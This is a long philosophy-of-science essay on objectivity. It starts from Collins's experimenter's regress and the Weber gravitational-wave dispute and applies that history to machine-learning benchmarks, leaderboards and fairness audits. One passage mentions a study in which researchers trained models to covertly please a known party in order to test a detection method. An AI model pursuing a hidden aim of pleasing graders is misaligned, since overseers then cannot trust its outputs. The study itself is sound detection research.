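The sociologist Harry Collins made a more specific argument about measurement. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts when heavy bodies accelerate. Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar with crystals that turned vibrations into an electrical signal. Heat and other noise constantly make such a bar vibrate, so he compared two bars far apart and counted how often both signals jumped at once. To estimate how many of these matches were due to chance, he repeated the count with one record shifted in time. He reported about seven more peaks a day than chance would produce, which implied about a thousand times more radiation than physicists expected.

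Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Weber found fault with all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five. Collins, who interviewed the physicists between 1972 and 1975, thought they were caught in a circle, which he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether strong waves are reaching the earth, physicists need a good detector. A good detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether strong waves are reaching the earth.

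The circle doesn't arise when everyone knows what success looks like. Collins had also studied physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser. Building one was difficult even for experts with good contacts, but nobody argued about whether a laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Physicists trying to detect gravitational waves had no such sign that a detector was working.

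According to Collins, the physicists judged experiments on other grounds. When asked why they trusted or distrusted an experiment, they mentioned the experimenter's personality, the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, objects that people may use such shortcuts even when scientific criteria exist, just as a reader may trust a newspaper's reputation even when the story could be checked.

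Collins thought the dispute ended around 1975 because of how the physicists presented their results. A group that found nothing could say that there were no waves or that it lacked the skill to detect them. Collins writes that Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unambiguous rejection of Weber, which seemed to trigger similar statements from others. One member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a negative result would have "sunk without trace".

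### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, thinks that physicists had good evidence against Weber and used it. In the encyclopedia entry he co-wrote, he says that the critics calibrated their own detectors with pulses of known energy and could detect them. Neither Weber nor critics who used his method of analysis could detect such pulses. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, and when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method, they still found no waves. Weber's analysis contained a programming error that produced false coincidences, and he had once reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart.

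A small calculation shows why calibration helps. Let $w$ be the probability that waves as strong as Weber's are reaching the earth, and $d$ the probability that a new detector would register them. If it registers nothing, the probability of strong waves falls to

$$P(\text{waves} \mid \text{nothing registered}) = \frac{w(1-d)}{1-wd}$$

Suppose $w$ is 50%. A negative result from a detector with only a 50% chance of working lowers $w$ to 33%. If calibration has raised $d$ to 95%, the same result lowers $w$ to about 5%. Six negative results from uncalibrated detectors would lower it to 1.5% if the detectors' failures were independent. If the detectors all shared one flaw, six negative results would lower $w$ no further than one would, to 33%.

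Collins answers that calibration need not end the regress, because physicists can dispute whether the test pulse resembles a gravitational wave. One physicist argued that a jolt at the end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. In the formula, a detector's success with test pulses raises $d$, the chance of detecting gravitational waves, only for people who think the pulses resemble the waves. Collins adds that Weber might have held out longer if he had rejected this kind of calibration.

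This is a real gap, but physicists could investigate it too. Weber suggested that his bars might amplify weak signals by releasing stored energy. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* describes how Ronald Drever and colleagues tested the idea by spending two months feeding a detector pulses too weak to register. None became detectable. Weber also thought the waves might come in longer pulses than his critics assumed, so the critics searched for long pulses. A defender could always have suggested something else, but each failed suggestion left less reason to expect the next to succeed.

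The critics also suspected Weber of trying different settings until a signal appeared. In a paper they wrote together in 2016, Franklin and Collins quote a physicist who said that Weber had a dozen ways to define a signal and tried 20 thresholds for each. Pure noise produces an excess of three standard deviations about 0.13% of the time. If all 240 combinations were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

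$$1 - (1-0.00135)^{240} \approx 28\%$$

The combinations would have overlapped, which lowers the figure. The physicist was also repeating a common belief rather than something he had seen. Weber denied the charge, and in 1976 he published results that showed an excess at several thresholds, but hardly anyone responded. This part of the history fits Collins's account better than Franklin's, since physicists dismissed the new evidence largely because Weber had lost credibility.

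Collins and Franklin now disagree less than they did. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational. Franklin accepts that no formal rule decided the matter, and they write in their joint paper that it is now impossible to believe that social factors play no part in the acceptance of results. Franklin also regards the case as unusual, because the right test signal is usually obvious. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's. The waves were much too weak for his bars to have registered.

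### When a low score discredits the test

Benchmarking can be circular in the same way. A good test of reasoning gives high scores to models that reason well, but researchers find out which models reason well by testing them. If a model with a strong reputation scores badly, the model may reason poorly or the test may be flawed.

Suppose that two researchers, a believer and a sceptic, see a model get a very low score on a new reasoning test. Before the result, the believer was 90% sure that the model could reason, and the sceptic was 20% sure. Both thought there was a 50% chance that the test was sound. For simplicity, assume that a sound test always reveals the ability and an unsound one always gives a low score. The formula for Weber's waves then applies to the model's ability, and it also applies to the test if $w$ and $d$ are swapped.

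| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| The model can reason, before the score | 90% | 20% |
| The model can reason, after the score | 82% | 11% |
| The test is sound, after the score | 9% | 44% |
| The model can reason, if both had been 95% sure of the test | 31% | 1% |

Both researchers respond correctly to the same score. The believer almost stops trusting the test, and the sceptic hardly changes their mind about anything. If they had first found independent reasons to trust the test, even the believer would have concluded from the score that the model probably couldn't reason.

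GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was a low score of this kind. OpenAI's researchers already thought highly of the model, so they blamed the setup, and changing two settings raised the score. A critic could say they adjusted the instrument until it gave the result they wanted. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in physics. Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size. He moved two metal plates further apart, got only whole charges, and concluded that the apparatus now worked. The sociologist Andrew Pickering took this to show that experimenters adjust their equipment and their theories until they fit together. Franklin replied that many earlier experiments had found whole charges, so Morpurgo's apparatus had at first failed an ordinary check.

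OpenAI also had a reason for changing the settings that did not depend on the score. Anyone could inspect the software and see that it deleted the model's reasoning after every move, and this would have been true even if the model had scored 70%. A change justified only by the better score would have deserved much more suspicion.

Benchmarks can be calibrated, but this raises Collins's question of whether the substitute used for calibration is enough like the real thing. ARC Prize's tests on members of the public showed that people could solve its games, but not that the standard software gave a language model a fair chance. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party and checked that their method identified that party, which is like sending test pulses into a detector. Someone could still ask whether a model deliberately trained to please graders resembles one that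 learned to do so during ordinary training.

High scores on prediction tasks are more like the laser. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Benjamin Recht, who led the repetition of ImageNet, notes that a successful machine learning paper shows that a certain method can predict some outcome. In his view, researchers can't validly conclude in a paper that the outcome is unpredictable, because someone may change the method slightly and succeed. Correct predictions on thousands of new cases show that a program can do the task, as long as nobody leaked the answers, but a program's failure doesn't show whether anyone could have succeeded.

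### The science wars

In the 1990s, scientists and their sympathisers accused this body of work of denying reality. The physicist Alan Sokal submitted a parody to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, which published it in 1996. The article claimed that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and supported the claim with deliberate nonsense about physics and mathematics. Sokal then revealed the hoax in a magazine.

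Sokal's hoax showed that the journal's editors had printed claims about physics without asking a physicist. Sokal later acknowledged that little could be concluded from its publication alone. It was poor evidence about Bloor or Collins, who had not published the article and did not write in that style. Ten years after the hoax, *Nature* reported a kind of reverse hoax. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

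A more serious objection is that relativism refutes itself. If every claim is true only relative to some community, then so is that claim, and people outside the community have no reason to accept it. Boghossian thought that a relativist might escape this argument, and offered a more careful one. Suppose that "there were dinosaurs" is only ever true according to a theory that people accept. Then either it is a plain fact that people accept the theory, in which case some facts aren't relative, or people accept it only according to a further theory, and so on without end. In the second case, "there were dinosaurs" would be a claim about an endless series of theories, which doesn't seem to be what anyone means by it.

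Boghossian's argument works against anyone who holds that all facts are relative, but Bloor says he doesn't hold this. He defines relativism as the denial that any scientific knowledge is absolute, meaning certain, final and true without qualification. He rejects "anything goes" and the phrase "true for you but not for me". The fourth rule of the strong programme requires that his own beliefs have causes too, but a belief with a cause can still be true.

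On this defence, his relativism is only the claim that science is fallible, which is hardly controversial because most of his opponents agree. The disagreement is then about how much the evidence explains, as it was between Franklin and Collins.

Collins advised sociologists to treat the natural world as if it had no more influence on scientists' beliefs than a fire has on the pictures people see in its flames. Bloor regards this as a rule of method rather than a claim about what exists, though he disagrees with it. The rule can be useful, because a sociologist who already knows that Weber was wrong may not notice how reasonable he looked in 1970. But a study that leaves out nature's influence from the start can't conclude that nature had none.

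### Recht and Lyotard on performance

Recht has recently revived some of these ideas in writing about machine learning. In *Benchmarking Culture*, he says that the field "has no foundation beyond evaluation", and adds that this is a description, not a complaint. Since no proof can show that a program will work on new examples, researchers persuade each other with scores on shared data.

He defines evaluation as measuring the gap between what people expect of a system and how it performs. Evaluators use numbers to make this fair to everyone, and they take averages to cover varied cases. Once they publish an average, developers try to raise it. Machine learning is a set of methods for finding the program with the best average on examples, so it does very well at these evaluations, almost by definition. A method that aimed at explanation would start at a disadvantage.

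Recht's *The Objective Pursuit of Knowledge* (2026) connects this to the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), Lyotard argued that people had stopped believing the grand stories that once justified science, such as the progress of humanity towards truth or freedom. He thought that in an age of computers they would value research by its performance, meaning its output relative to its input. Briggs (2015) quotes his prediction that knowledge which can't be translated into computer language "will be abandoned". Recht's main example is medicine based on statistical trials, from which doctors learn what works best on average but much less about the individual patient. He finds it ironic that people who see themselves as defenders of reason against postmodernism have built the world Lyotard described.

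The comparison fits the complaint that machine learning neglects problems without a score. However, the statistician Shalizi notes that Lyotard's grand stories were about why science is worth pursuing, not why it is reliable. A government that pays only for research that raises crop yields may be narrow-minded, but its yield figures can still be accurate. Performance also differs from agreement, because a program that fails to predict tomorrow's rainfall gets the same score even if every researcher expected it to succeed. Recht's description of machine learning is therefore compatible with a fairly strong form of realism about what programs can predict.

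He thinks this is changing for chatbots and coding agents. Programmers judge these products largely by experience, and customers judge them by deciding what to pay for. Those judgements are more social than a score on held-out pictures, but they also depend on how the products behave, since a programmer will notice if the code doesn't run.

### Benchmarks as a structural injustice

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who gains from benchmarks. They argue that benchmarking involves four of the five forms of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described.

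- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve scores on a benchmark, but the companies with the most computing power and customers gain most from the improvements.
- **Marginalisation:** researchers who can't afford to compete, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** researchers and users have to rely on standards that they can't realistically change or check.
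- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's standard of a good answer passes for a neutral one.

The evidence is strongest for the last of these. An analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, found that several had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. Most of the popular language model benchmarks test only English. A developer who wants a higher score then has little reason to pay for data about other regions, so the test's bias can pass into the model.

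The charge of exploitation is more debatable, because shared tests such as DARPA's contests and the Netflix Prize have also helped outsiders. Branford and Kraft would answer that competing now often takes computing power that only rich organisations have. That is true of training the largest models, but less true of writing a new test or finding errors in an old one.

Branford and Kraft don't accuse most researchers of bad intentions. Young used the term structural injustice for harm that arises when many people follow accepted practices without meaning to hurt anyone. Maeve McKeown later distinguished cases that powerful organisations could put right but don't, and Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in this group. They want regulators to create places where the people affected can contest how a system is tested. They still aim for objectivity, but follow philosophers such as Donna Haraway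 in thinking that it requires many partial perspectives.

### What would make a score nothing more than agreement?

These critics support at least three different conclusions: that scores have social causes, that scores serve interests, and that nothing makes a score true beyond people's agreement about it. The critics are often cited together as if they had all shown the same thing.

Ordinary history, such as that of DARPA's contests or ImageNet's labels, is enough to show that scores have social causes. Under Bloor's symmetry principle, sound benchmarks need this kind of historical explanation as much as flawed ones do, and Franklin could accept both points.

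To show that scores serve interests, a critic also has to identify who gains and how their interests affect which scores people see. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* provides some evidence. It finds that the benchmarks companies highlight are often presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and it concludes that they work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. But a score can be correct even if a company highlights it only because it is favorable. To show that an interest has made a score wrong, a critic needs to identify how it did so, such as through leaked answers or the use of an unreleased version of the model.

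The claim that scores have no truth beyond agreement needs the much stronger premise that nothing except agreement can decide between rival results. Collins's regress is the best attempt to supply that premise. Like Duhem's argument, it shows that logic alone never settles whether to blame the model or the test, but the evidence may still favour one explanation over the other. In the invented example, the believer and the sceptic could both have judged better by checking the test, and in Weber's case physicists did make such checks.

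The claim is also hard to reconcile with the critics' own complaints. Branford and Kraft say that biased benchmarks hide how poorly some systems work for some people. If a system worked well whenever it scored well on the accepted benchmark, there would be no poor performance for the benchmark to hide. Users who got bad answers in Swahili could then report only that they disagreed with the experts.

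Agreement matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Whether a picture shows a 7 depends partly on a convention about what a 7 looks like, and whether a comment is toxic depends on how people react to it. According to Branford and Kraft, much of the research on toxic language came to rely on a single automatic scorer, Perspective API. Such a scorer measures a social property, but it can still be wrong. Every laboratory could accept its rating of a comment as harmless even if most people who read the comment found it insulting.

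## Accounts that keep objectivity and grant the social context

If a program rates an insulting comment as harmless, the people insulted can point out the mistake even if every laboratory accepts the rating. Several philosophers have built accounts of objectivity on this kind of correction. They agree with the sociologists that scientists work in groups and bring interests and assumptions to their work. But they think some groups are more objective than others, and that we can tell which by how they criticise and test their claims.

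### Popper on friendly and hostile rivals

Karl Popper attributed scientific objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and thought it was a mistake to look for it in a scientist's state of mind. The passage is from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and is reprinted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). If a physicist feels certain that a theory is right, rivals take this as a challenge and look for mistakes, so errors can come to light even if the physicist is not impartial.

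Popper imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that agree with the science of the day. Popper denied that this would be science, because Crusoe has nobody to check his results or correct his prejudices. DARPA's 1987 speech contest is much closer to Popper's idea of science. The engineers at BBN and the experts who despised their methods were both partisan, but the contest gave each side a way to show that the other was wrong.

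Crusoe is an awkward example for Popper, though. If he repeats an experiment with several instruments and keeps getting the same result, he surely has some evidence, even if nobody else has seen it. Popper seems to have explained why the public can rely on science, not what makes a result accurate. A more serious objection is that rivals find only the mistakes they are in a position to notice, so two laboratories can criticize each other for years without questioning an assumption they share. In a 1961 debate with Popper, Theodor Adorno argued that criticism should extend to society as a whole, including the scientific institutions Popper relied on.

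### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino's account in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) centres on shared assumptions. She argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, which can carry values. One of her examples is the chipped stones left by early humans. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering was at least as important, thought they were for digging up and preparing plants. The two groups could disagree without either being dishonest, and closer study of the stones might not have settled the matter.

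People rarely notice an assumption that seems obvious to them, so Longino relied on critics who don't share it. *Objectivity Rehabilitated* (Axtell 2016) quotes her as writing that accepted knowledge should have "survived criticism from multiple points of view". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her four conditions for a community where this can happen. The community needs venues for criticism, such as peer review. It must change what it does in response to criticism, at least in the long run. Its members must share standards that critics can appeal to. Qualified members must also have equal intellectual authority, so that a good objection counts as much from a student as from a professor.

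Somebody has to decide who is "qualified." An astronomy department doesn't have to debate everyone who thinks the earth is flat, but a community that makes this decision for itself can exclude awkward critics while treating everyone who remains as an equal. Longino could reply that a critic earns a hearing by appealing to the shared standards. This works best where anyone can check the objection, as when a person with no degree finds a picture of a 7 labeled "1" and only has to show it to people.

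### Does machine learning meet them?

Machine learning has fairly good venues for criticism. Researchers have published hundreds of papers criticizing benchmarks, and LMArena answered its critics in public. But critics also need access to what they are criticizing, and companies keep their training data secret. Readers of Chatbot Arena could not object to Meta's 27 private versions until Singh and colleagues found evidence of them in the voting records. With FrontierMath, even the mathematicians' readers didn't know who had paid for the questions.

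Complaints about particular leaderboards have had more effect than criticism of common habits. ARC Prize began publishing results from two kinds of setup after OpenAI complained about one of them, and LMArena promised new rules on provisional scores. But although statisticians have long recommended error bars, few of the papers that Hutchinson and colleagues examined reported any measure of spread. Several well-known language model tests still score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Longino's condition concerns the long run, so slow change need not violate it. However, Highleyman called his handwriting data a temporary standard more than sixty years ago, and laboratories have continued to outgrow temporary standards since then.

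Shared standards in machine learning are less of a strength than they first appear. Nearly everyone accepts that developers should not train on the test data, and a critic who shows that they did has won the argument. But researchers have no comparable agreement about what makes a test a good measure of reasoning, and companies don't even agree on which tests to highlight when they release a model. Where researchers do agree, the standard may be too narrow. If accuracy is all that counts, someone who objects that a method wastes energy or that nobody can understand it has no accepted rule to cite.

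Equal authority is the hardest condition to meet. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that about a dozen institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use. Their figures end in 2020, before ChatGPT. More recently, Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

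This concentration does not prove that authority is unequal in Longino's sense. Researchers may choose a Stanford dataset because it is good, and her condition concerns whose objections are considered, not who produces the most. A better test would compare how the field responds to equally good criticisms from famous and obscure laboratories. Small academic teams have had influence, as when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set. That project needed photographs, paid workers and access to published networks, whereas a critic who suspects that a company trained its model on leaked questions usually needs the company's help, which the company can refuse.

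### A good community can still be wrong

A community could meet all four conditions and accept something false. The necessary evidence may not exist yet, or everyone may share the same blind spot. A small calculation shows how much blind spots matter. Suppose a published result contains a flaw, and each of $N$ critics independently has a chance $p$ of noticing it. Suppose also that there is a chance $s$ that the flaw rests on an assumption all the critics share, in which case none of them will notice. The flaw survives with probability

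$$s + (1-s)(1-p)^N$$

If 50 critics each have a 10% chance of noticing a flaw and share no assumptions, the flaw survives 0.5% of the time. If there is a 20% chance ($s$) that a shared assumption hides the flaw from all of them, it survives 20.4% of the time. Adding another 50 critics with the same background would lower this only to 20.0%. Adding one outsider instead, who doesn't share the assumption and has the same 10% chance of noticing, would lower it to 18.4%.

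Longino can accept that objective communities make mistakes. She treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and a community that invites criticism is more likely to discover its errors. This means her conditions describe an objective procedure but cannot guarantee an objective result. It also means a community should care who its critics are as well as how many it has.

### Harding's strong objectivity

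Sandra Harding drew the more radical conclusion that ordinary scientific method cannot detect values that all scientists hold. Harding (1993) explains in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that repeating an experiment works well for exposing values that differ between laboratories, because the results then differ too. If everyone brings the same values, the results agree and nothing looks wrong. Harding therefore objects that objectivity is not strict enough, whereas many of its critics have complained that it is too strict.

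Her remedy, strong objectivity, has two parts. Scientists should examine themselves, including their social position and what it leads them to assume, as rigorously as they examine their subject. They should also begin their research from the lives of marginalized people. In one example, which she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did most of the cooking, cleaning and care that left men free for abstract work. The better the women did it, the less the men noticed it as work. A sociologist who starts from these women's days will ask why they do this work and what depends on it, which might not occur to someone who has always had it done for them.

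Speech recognition is a similar case, since TIMIT left out speakers with foreign accents. A program might get 5% of words wrong for most users but 25% wrong for the one in ten with a strong accent. Its average error rate would be 7%, which looks respectable. Developers who begin with the users it serves badly will measure the error rate for those users separately. None of the papers in Hutchinson and colleagues' survey did this.

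Harding rejects relativism. She says sexist and feminist theories usually contradict each other, like the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round, so they can't both be true. She also denies that only the oppressed can do this kind of research. Hegel was not a slave, but he argued that we can better understand the relation between master and slave by starting from the slave's activities. Harding later argues in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* that researchers need a standpoint outside their discipline to get enough distance to judge its standards.

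Critics see a contradiction here, which Axtell calls the bias paradox. Standpoint theorists hold that all knowledge comes from some social position and is therefore partial, but also that some positions give a less partial view than others. That comparison seems to require an impartial place from which to judge. But people often compare partial views without one. Two witnesses to a car crash each see only part of it, and we can still find out that one had a better view of the traffic light. In the speech example, the developers who measured both error rates know everything the others know and more.

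The encyclopedia raises a different doubt, that class, race and gender may have little to do with theories in physics. The doubt seems justified for much of physics, and for the narrow question of whether a program's output matches MNIST's labels. Harding's argument is much stronger when a test concerns language, work or behaviour.

### Does a standpoint give answers?

Harding says that marginal lives supply research problems but not solutions, which may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of policymakers. Alison Wylie goes further in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), arguing that people who live under domination may know some things better than the privileged do because of what they typically experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* includes both ideas in one of the theory's three main claims, that marginalised groups are better placed to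 be aware of certain things and to ask certain questions.

The Fragile Families Challenge partly supports Wylie. The girl who did better than the models predicted, and her relatives, already knew about the outside help that the survey had missed. But they could not have known from their own experience how often such help improves children's grades. Someone would have to study many families to find that out.

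Speakers with strong accents are in the same position. They know that a program keeps misunderstanding them, but probably not whether the cause is the microphone, the training data or an unusual vocabulary. The people targeted by toxic comments know more, because whether a remark is insulting depends partly on how they take it. They may still disagree among themselves, so asking one convenient informant to speak for all of them does not give an evaluator a standpoint.

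### Haraway's partial views

Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, wanted to avoid both a detached view of everything and the idea that science is only persuasion. She had used social constructionist arguments herself and grew nervous about where they led. In *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), she mocks "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She thinks relativists perform the same trick, because people who treat all positions as equal also avoid having a position of their own.

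She argues instead that every view is partial and that a person can be objective only by admitting where theirs comes from. Her main examples come from eyesight. A dog sees less colour than we do and smells much more. Technicians assemble colour photographs of distant planets from digital signals and choose how to enhance them, though the results look like what a traveller would see through a window. Such pictures can be accurate, and scientists who understand this process can learn a great deal from them.

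Admitting one's position also makes one answerable, which matters most to Haraway. If a claim is presented as coming from nowhere, nobody has to defend the choices behind it. The ambition to map the entire world of objects with ImageNet comes close to the god trick. TIMIT's documentation made more modest claims about a much smaller dataset. It listed who the speakers were and whom the makers had left out, so users could object to the selection or add other speakers.

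Haraway calls the standpoints of the oppressed preferable but not "innocent". She doesn't think a view is right because it comes from below, and she says that learning to see from there takes skill. This makes her account more plausible, but it leaves little guidance for when two honest, partial views conflict. She rejects simply adding them together, and being answerable for a claim doesn't make it true, since a laboratory can describe exactly how it chose its speakers and still make a mistake in its arithmetic.

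### Mayo's severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to choose between conflicting claims. She agrees with Popper that a claim should survive serious attempts to refute it, but she found the usual Popperian accounts of a serious attempt inadequate. Her own requirement, which she first proposed in 1991, is that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed its falsity. In its simplest form,

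$$\text{severity} = P(\text{a less favourable result} \mid \text{the claim is false})$$

Suppose a new system beats an old one by one percentage point on a test of 1,000 questions. The two give equally good answers to 900 of them. Of the other 100, only the new system is right on 55 and only the old one is right on 45. If the systems were equally good, each of these 100 questions would be like a coin toss, and a coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. The severity of the test is therefore only about 82%, and a careful reader would want more evidence. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, equally good systems would produce a lead this large less than 0.1% of the time.

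These figures apply only if the developers tried one new system. If they tried ten and reported the best, they had ten chances to get a good result by luck.

| Size of test | Chance of a one-point lead for one equally good system | Chance that at least one of ten gets such a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions | 18% | 87% |
| 10,000 questions | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The last column treats the ten results as independent, but they would be correlated because all ten systems answer the same questions, so the true chances are lower. Still, on the smaller test the developers could easily have found a one-point gain without improving anything, and readers can't allow for this unless they know how many versions the developers tried.

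Severity also depends on the claim being tested. With 10,000 questions, the test is severe for the claim that the new system does better on questions from this source, but it may not test at all whether the system reasons better. The system would have got the same score if its reasoning had not improved but the developers had trained it on similar questions.

*Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, an essay on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, extends the argument to fairness audits. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff (2024) described how a company can try many fairness measures on many groups of people and report only the convenient results. Four ways of grouping people and five measures make 20 comparisons. If a system treats everyone equally and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$,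 or about 64%. A hostile auditor can therefore usually find unfairness where there is none, and a friendly one can look for a measure that hides real unfairness. One standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it requires auditors to disclose how many they made.

Mayo objects to searching through data when the search makes a false claim easy to support, but she accepts other searches. Police who compare a criminal's DNA with a whole database are looking for any match, but they know that somebody left the sample, and a reliable test will rarely match the wrong person.

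Many Bayesian statisticians reject part of Mayo's account of severity. They measure evidence by how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis, so what the researcher would have done with other data does not matter. A result of 55 wins out of 100 is the same evidence whether the researcher planned to stop at 100 or to continue until the new system was ahead. Mayo replies that a researcher who can keep testing indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" difference, even between equal systems. Her argument seems stronger for benchmark readers, who want to know how often such findings are wrong. But Bayesians can fairly object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was before the test. For example, a one-point gain from ten times as much training data is easier to believe than the same gain from renaming the files.

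### Mayo and Recht on leaderboards

Mayo presented these ideas at a conference at Emory University in March 2025, with Benjamin Recht in the audience. Her commentator, the philosopher Ben Jantzen, said that leaderboards are not severe tests. Competitors can submit repeatedly and may rise in the ranking without getting better at new cases.

Mayo defended the competitions. Organisers typically hide part of the test data, show scores only on the rest during the contest, and use the hidden part for the final ranking. They also limit the number of entries. Recht then surprised her by apparently denying that such restrictions were needed. By Mayo's account, he had argued on his blog that contestants should in theory be able to climb a leaderboard with a model that fails on hidden data, but that he did not see this happen in practice and did not know why.

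Mayo objected that this showed only that the theory doesn't fit real contests or that contestants don't try to exploit the leaderboard. She also noted that a paper Recht had co-written, and cited in support, tested whether models had the same accuracy on the public and hidden data. The tests often found a statistically significant difference, although she granted that the differences might be small.

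By Mayo's own standard, Recht's evidence deserves more weight than she gives it. Severity depends on how often a procedure misleads people, and a long record of contests is direct evidence about that, whether or not anyone can explain it. A statistically significant difference doesn't undermine the record by itself, because with a million test items, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant but would rarely change the winner. However, the record comes from contests with hidden data, so it can't show that organisers could safely stop hiding data. Jantzen also pointed out that even perfect agreement between two parts of one dataset is little evidence of how a system will perform on the different data it will encounter in use.

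Mayo remained undecided about whether climbing a leaderboard resembles the selective reporting she criticises. Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games on ARC-AGI-3, which is a clearer case of such reporting because luck could only raise the total.

### Models as part of a society

All these accounts concern how people should test a claim about a system. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should not test a generative model on its own, because its behavior depends on who prompts it, what they want and which institution deploys it. Its answers in turn affect what people think and ask next. Johnson calls these circuits Machine–Society–Human Loops. She wants evaluators to describe them, report a range of results instead of a single verdict, and state their own assumptions.

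Her World Values Benchmark applies this to moral and political questions. It takes questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, abortion and freedom. Johnson puts each question to a model in several wordings, estimates how probable each answer is, and compares the result with the answers people gave. One of her measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in one common form is

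$$D = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the share of people in a country who chose answer $i$ and $Q_i$ is the model's probability for it. If a model is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, its divergence from a country that is split 80 to 20 is about 0.19. From a country that is split 55 to 45 it is only 0.005. A value of 0 means that the two match exactly.

Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Its answers about whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. A single bias score would require someone to decide which country had the right answer. Reporting the model's divergence from each country lets a Dutch reader and a Russian reader accept the same figures and draw different conclusions.

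PaLM also responded differently when asked how important religion is than when asked how unimportant it is. Johnson concludes from such cases that a model has no hidden answer for the evaluator to find, and that prompting helps create what it appears to reveal. She compares this with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, which rules out certain theories in which particles carry definite results before anyone measures them.

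The comparison is a weak argument against the independence claim. A model's weights determine the probability of each answer to each wording before anyone types the question. PaLM may have had no single opinion about religion, but it had a definite tendency to respond one way to the first wording and another way to the second. Johnson's evidence supports the narrower point that an evaluator who tries only one wording has measured one of these tendencies and should not present it as the model's values.

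Another difficulty is that a description of many interacting influences doesn't give a hospital a threshold for deciding whether to use a system. Johnson's benchmark also depends on choices, such as which survey to trust and how to match a model's words with the survey's answers. Like Haraway, she would presumably answer that evaluators should disclose these choices. Disclosure lets critics challenge them, but the hospital still eventually needs somebody to set a standard and test the system against it severely.

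### One concept of objectivity or several?

Popper, Longino, Harding, Haraway and Mayo all use the word "objectivity" or something close to it, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Heather Douglas argued in 2004 that the word has eight distinct senses, none of which reduces to the others. She grouped them by whether they concern people's dealings with the world, an individual's reasoning or the way a community works. For example, a result is objective in one sense if several independent methods lead to it, and in another if everyone who looks at the evidence agrees. She thought that calling something objective in any of these senses amounts to endorsing it and telling others to do the same.

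Hoyningen-Huene thinks there is only one concept of objectivity. A report is objective if everything in it comes from the thing it describes and none of it from distortions by the person who wrote it. Agreement, independent methods and freedom from values are signs that a report is objective, or ways to make it so, but they can all mislead. Hoyningen-Huene compares Douglas's approach with Bridgman's treatment of length. Most people would rather say there is one length and several ways to measure it.

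He also argues that trust can't be what unites the senses, since we trust a friend who keeps promises but don't call the friend objective for that reason. Inkeri Koskinen similarly proposes that we call something objective when we can rely on it because people have guarded against specifically human failings. If a power cut destroys a tenth of a model's answers, the score will be wrong, but we wouldn't say the evaluators lacked objectivity, as we would if they had thrown away the worst tenth themselves.

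In one of Hoyningen-Huene's examples, ten thousand people attend a demonstration and a hundred of them riot. A newspaper describes the rioters at length and barely mentions anyone else. Every sentence is true, but the report is not objective, because the reporter's selection has distorted it. A company that publishes its five best benchmark results out of thirty does the same thing. On his account, we can call each score accurate and the announcement unobjective without needing two concepts.

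The single concept also fits how people react to an error. If a picture of a 7 has the label "1", all laboratories will agree on the score, and Douglas could say that the score is objective in one sense and not in another. Researchers who notice the label usually correct it, which suggests that they cared about agreement mainly as a sign of something else. This counts in favour of Hoyningen-Huene, though Douglas is right that the signs are different enough to need separate checks.

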